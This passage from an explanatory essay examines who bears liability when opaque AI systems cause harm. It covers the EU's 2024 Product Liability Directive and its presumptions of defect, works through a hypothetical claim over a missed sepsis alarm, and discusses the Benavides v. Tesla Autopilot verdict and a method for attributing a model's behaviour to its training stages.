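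The woman with the kidney infection could use this calculation to argue that the designers were careless, but she would still have to prove that a design choice caused her low score and that the low score caused her kidney failure. Opacity makes the first link hard to prove. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* explains that a claimant needs at least the expertise and money to test a model from outside, and ideally access to the company's own systems. It describes this difficulty as a failure of evidence, because a harm can be plainly foreseeable even if nobody can trace it to a particular parameter or setting.

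### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but the original directive suited software badly. *Towards an Accountability Framework for AI* (Boch, Hohma and Trauth, 2022) pointed out that the directive defined products as movable objects, whereas companies usually supply AI as a service. It was also difficult to divide an AI system into components for which different firms could be liable.

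Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. The old rules will still apply to earlier products, including most of the AI in use today. A directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another, so if a country misses the deadline, claimants there will have to rely on its existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

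| Article | Main rule for AI |
|---|---|
| 4 | Software is a product. |
| 7 | A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If its purpose is to prevent damage, a court takes into account any failure to do so. |
| 9 | Once a claimant has made her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. |
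| 10 | The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but courts presume some of these in certain circumstances. |
| 11 | A manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. |

Under Article 10, a court presumes that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

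The presumption in Article 10(4) is the most important one for opaque systems. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that what she cannot fully prove is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who could prove the causal link only by explaining how an AI system works internally. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

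The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not qualify by themselves, so neither April nor the refused borrower could claim under it. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who had to prove fault. If a claimant had established a defendant's fault, and that fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, a court could have presumed that the fault caused the output. Opacity makes this link between design and output hard to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims based on fault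 therefore still depend on the law of each member state.

### Suing over the missed alarm

Suppose the woman with the kidney infection lives in the EU and the sepsis alarm went on sale there in 2027. She could first ask a court to order disclosure. Her score of 22, her later diagnosis and published criticism of antibiotic orders as a predictor would probably make her claim plausible enough for the court to agree. She could then obtain the maker's test results and perhaps have an expert run her record through the alarm again with an antibiotic order added.

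If the maker had overwritten the version of the model that scored her, the maker would have nothing to disclose. The AI Act's logging duties may help future claimants. According to the Product Liability Directive's preamble, a court can presume a defect if a product lacks the logging functions the law requires. But a log that meets the legal requirements may not preserve the model itself.

The missed alarm alone would probably not prove a defect. Although the alarm's purpose is to prevent harm, people are not entitled to expect it to catch every case if the maker states in the instructions that it misses four in ten. She would have a better argument if the alarm was much worse at finding sepsis in patients without antibiotic orders and the maker had not disclosed this.

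Suppose adding the order to her record raises her score only to 28, still below the threshold of 30, and the experts disagree about the rest of the explanation. She could then invoke Article 10(4). The court might find a defect likely if tests showed that the alarm caught 60 per cent of all sepsis cases but only 35 per cent of those without antibiotic orders. The maker would then have to disprove the defect.

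The second causal link, from the low score to her kidney failure, depends on medicine. Suppose that 40 per cent of patients like her suffer kidney failure if treatment starts six hours late, and 15 per cent if it starts promptly. If prompt treatment never causes kidney failure, the probability that it would have spared her is

(40 − 15) / 40 = 62.5%.

But an alert would have helped only if somebody had responded to it. If nurses respond in time to 80 per cent of alerts, the probability falls to

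0.8 × 62.5% = 50%.

An English or American court would usually require a probability of more than 50 per cent. The directive gives no figure for "likely", so national courts will have to decide how strong her evidence must be. Explaining the network would not change either calculation, because the figures come from studies of patients and nurses.

The maker might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence would probably fail, because researchers had already named antibiotic orders as a possible reason for another alarm's poor performance.

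If she sued for negligence instead, she would have to prove that the designers were careless, and she could not use the directive's presumptions. But she could also sue the hospital, which chose the threshold and decided how staff should treat patients with low scores. The directive applies to a hospital only if the hospital acts as a manufacturer, for instance by substantially modifying the alarm. Choosing a threshold from the range the maker offers probably does not count as a substantial modification, but retraining the model on the hospital's own patients might.

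### Who should bear the risk of unexplained behaviour?

Under ordinary rules, the claimant loses if nobody can establish why the alarm gave her a low score. Under the presumption in Article 10(4), the designer bears the risk of this uncertainty instead. This is reasonable because the designer chose the model, is best placed to test it, and can insure against claims and include the cost in the price. Potential liability also gives the designer a reason to keep records and investigate faults.

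*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes a similar presumption for the United States. If a system caused a foreseeable kind of harm, the court would presume that the system was defective. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that it had taken adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

However, these presumptions could make a designer pay for harm that its system did not cause. The infection might have damaged the woman's kidneys even with prompt treatment, and the designer may be no more able than she is to prove whether it would have. Liability could also discourage useful systems. The maker of an alarm that saves 50 patients and misses 20 may be sued by the 20, but a company that decides not to sell the alarm cannot be sued by the 50 it would have saved. Makers might choose simpler models that are easier to defend in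 court but catch fewer cases, which is the harm to patients that London feared. Companies that keep opaque models might try to rebut a presumption with whichever post-hoc explanation is most convenient.

These objections apply more strongly to the American proposal than to the European rule. Any alarm will foreseeably miss some patients, so on a broad reading of "foreseeable kind", its maker would begin every case under a presumption of defect. Article 10(4) at least requires the claimant to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can also respond without explaining the network, for example by producing a sound test in which the alarm worked equally well for patients without antibiotic orders. Expecting such a test seems fair, because a careful maker would have run one before release.

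Making a company pay is harder to justify when it has run every practicable test and the injury is still unexplained. Payment is then closer to insurance than to a judgement about the product. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* mentions the American vaccine injury fund, which is financed by a tax on each dose. About 60 per cent of its awards are settlements, which the government pays without deciding whether the vaccine was to blame. A similar fund for medical AI could compensate patients without anyone having to explain a model. But if it replaced lawsuits, designers would no longer have to defend their choices in court, so someone would have to question them elsewhere.

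### Tesla's crash data

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how an American jury can deal with these issues without the European presumptions. In April 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo.

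Her family and Angulo argued that Autopilot was defectively designed, because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Tesla blamed the driver, whose foot was on the accelerator, overriding the car's cruise control.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was

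0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million.

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial.

The jurors could decide all this without knowing how Autopilot's neural networks processed images. They had to consider where Tesla allowed people to use the system, how it monitored drivers and what it told them. As in Tempe, a distracted person had failed to supervise an automated system whose designers relied on that person's attention. But a civil jury can divide responsibility between the person and the company, which the Arizona prosecution could not do.

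The plaintiffs and Tesla also disputed how the company had handled the car's data. Shortly after the crash, the car sent a record of it to Tesla's servers, but Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the record. An expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer and found evidence that Tesla had received it. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence, but Tesla said it had made mistakes and had not hidden anything deliberately.

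American judges can penalise a party that withholds or destroys evidence, for instance by letting jurors assume it was unfavourable. The European directive goes further and requires courts to presume a defect if the defendant fails in its duty to disclose relevant evidence. Under either system, though, the claimant first has to discover that the evidence exists, and few injured people could afford the expert who found Tesla's data.

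### Dividing the cause among developers

Tesla designed both the car and Autopilot, but several organisations often contribute to one AI model. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, propose a way to estimate how much each stage of a model's training contributed to its behaviour. They define the effect of a stage S as

effect of S = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S).

x is a particular case, θ is the finished model's weights, and "θ without S" is the weights the model would have had if S had not happened. The function γ measures some aspect of the model's behaviour, such as the probability it assigns to the correct answer.

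Retraining the model without the stage would measure this effect directly, but it takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate it from records of the original training. They calculate how each update changed the weights and how later updates carried that change forward, then add up the effects of all the updates in the stage.

They checked the estimates by retraining models without particular stages. For a model trained on chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, the correlations between the estimated and actual effects of the three stages were 0.93, 0.98 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect. For photographs of faces, the correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.84. In another experiment, a model that identified blonde hair had partly learned to rely on gender. When the researchers retrained it without the two stages that the method had identified as most responsible, it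 relied on gender less.

The method has serious limits as evidence. It is least reliable for the early stages of training, because a small change then can have much larger effects by the end. It requires detailed training records, and nobody has shown that it works for very large models. If someone deliberately spread corrupted data evenly through the training, the affected parts would be harder to identify.

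Even with a perfect estimate of cause, a court would still have to decide who was at fault. Suppose the sepsis alarm's maker trained the network and the hospital then tuned it on local records. If the woman would have scored 34 without the tuning, the tuning lowered her score by 12 points, to below the threshold. But the hospital may have followed the maker's instructions, and the tuning may have made the alarm better for most patients.

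Alternatively, both sets of records may have taught the network to rely on antibiotic orders. Removing either stage alone might then leave her score at 22. The method would assign each stage an effect of zero, even though together they produced the fault.

European claimants can often avoid this problem. If several companies are liable for the same damage under Directive 2024/2853, the claimant can recover the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then seek a contribution from the others. Estimates of each stage's effect would be most useful in the dispute between the companies, because they are more likely than the claimant to have the training records. The companies would still have to argue about fault, since a choice that was reasonable at the time can greatly change a model's behaviour.
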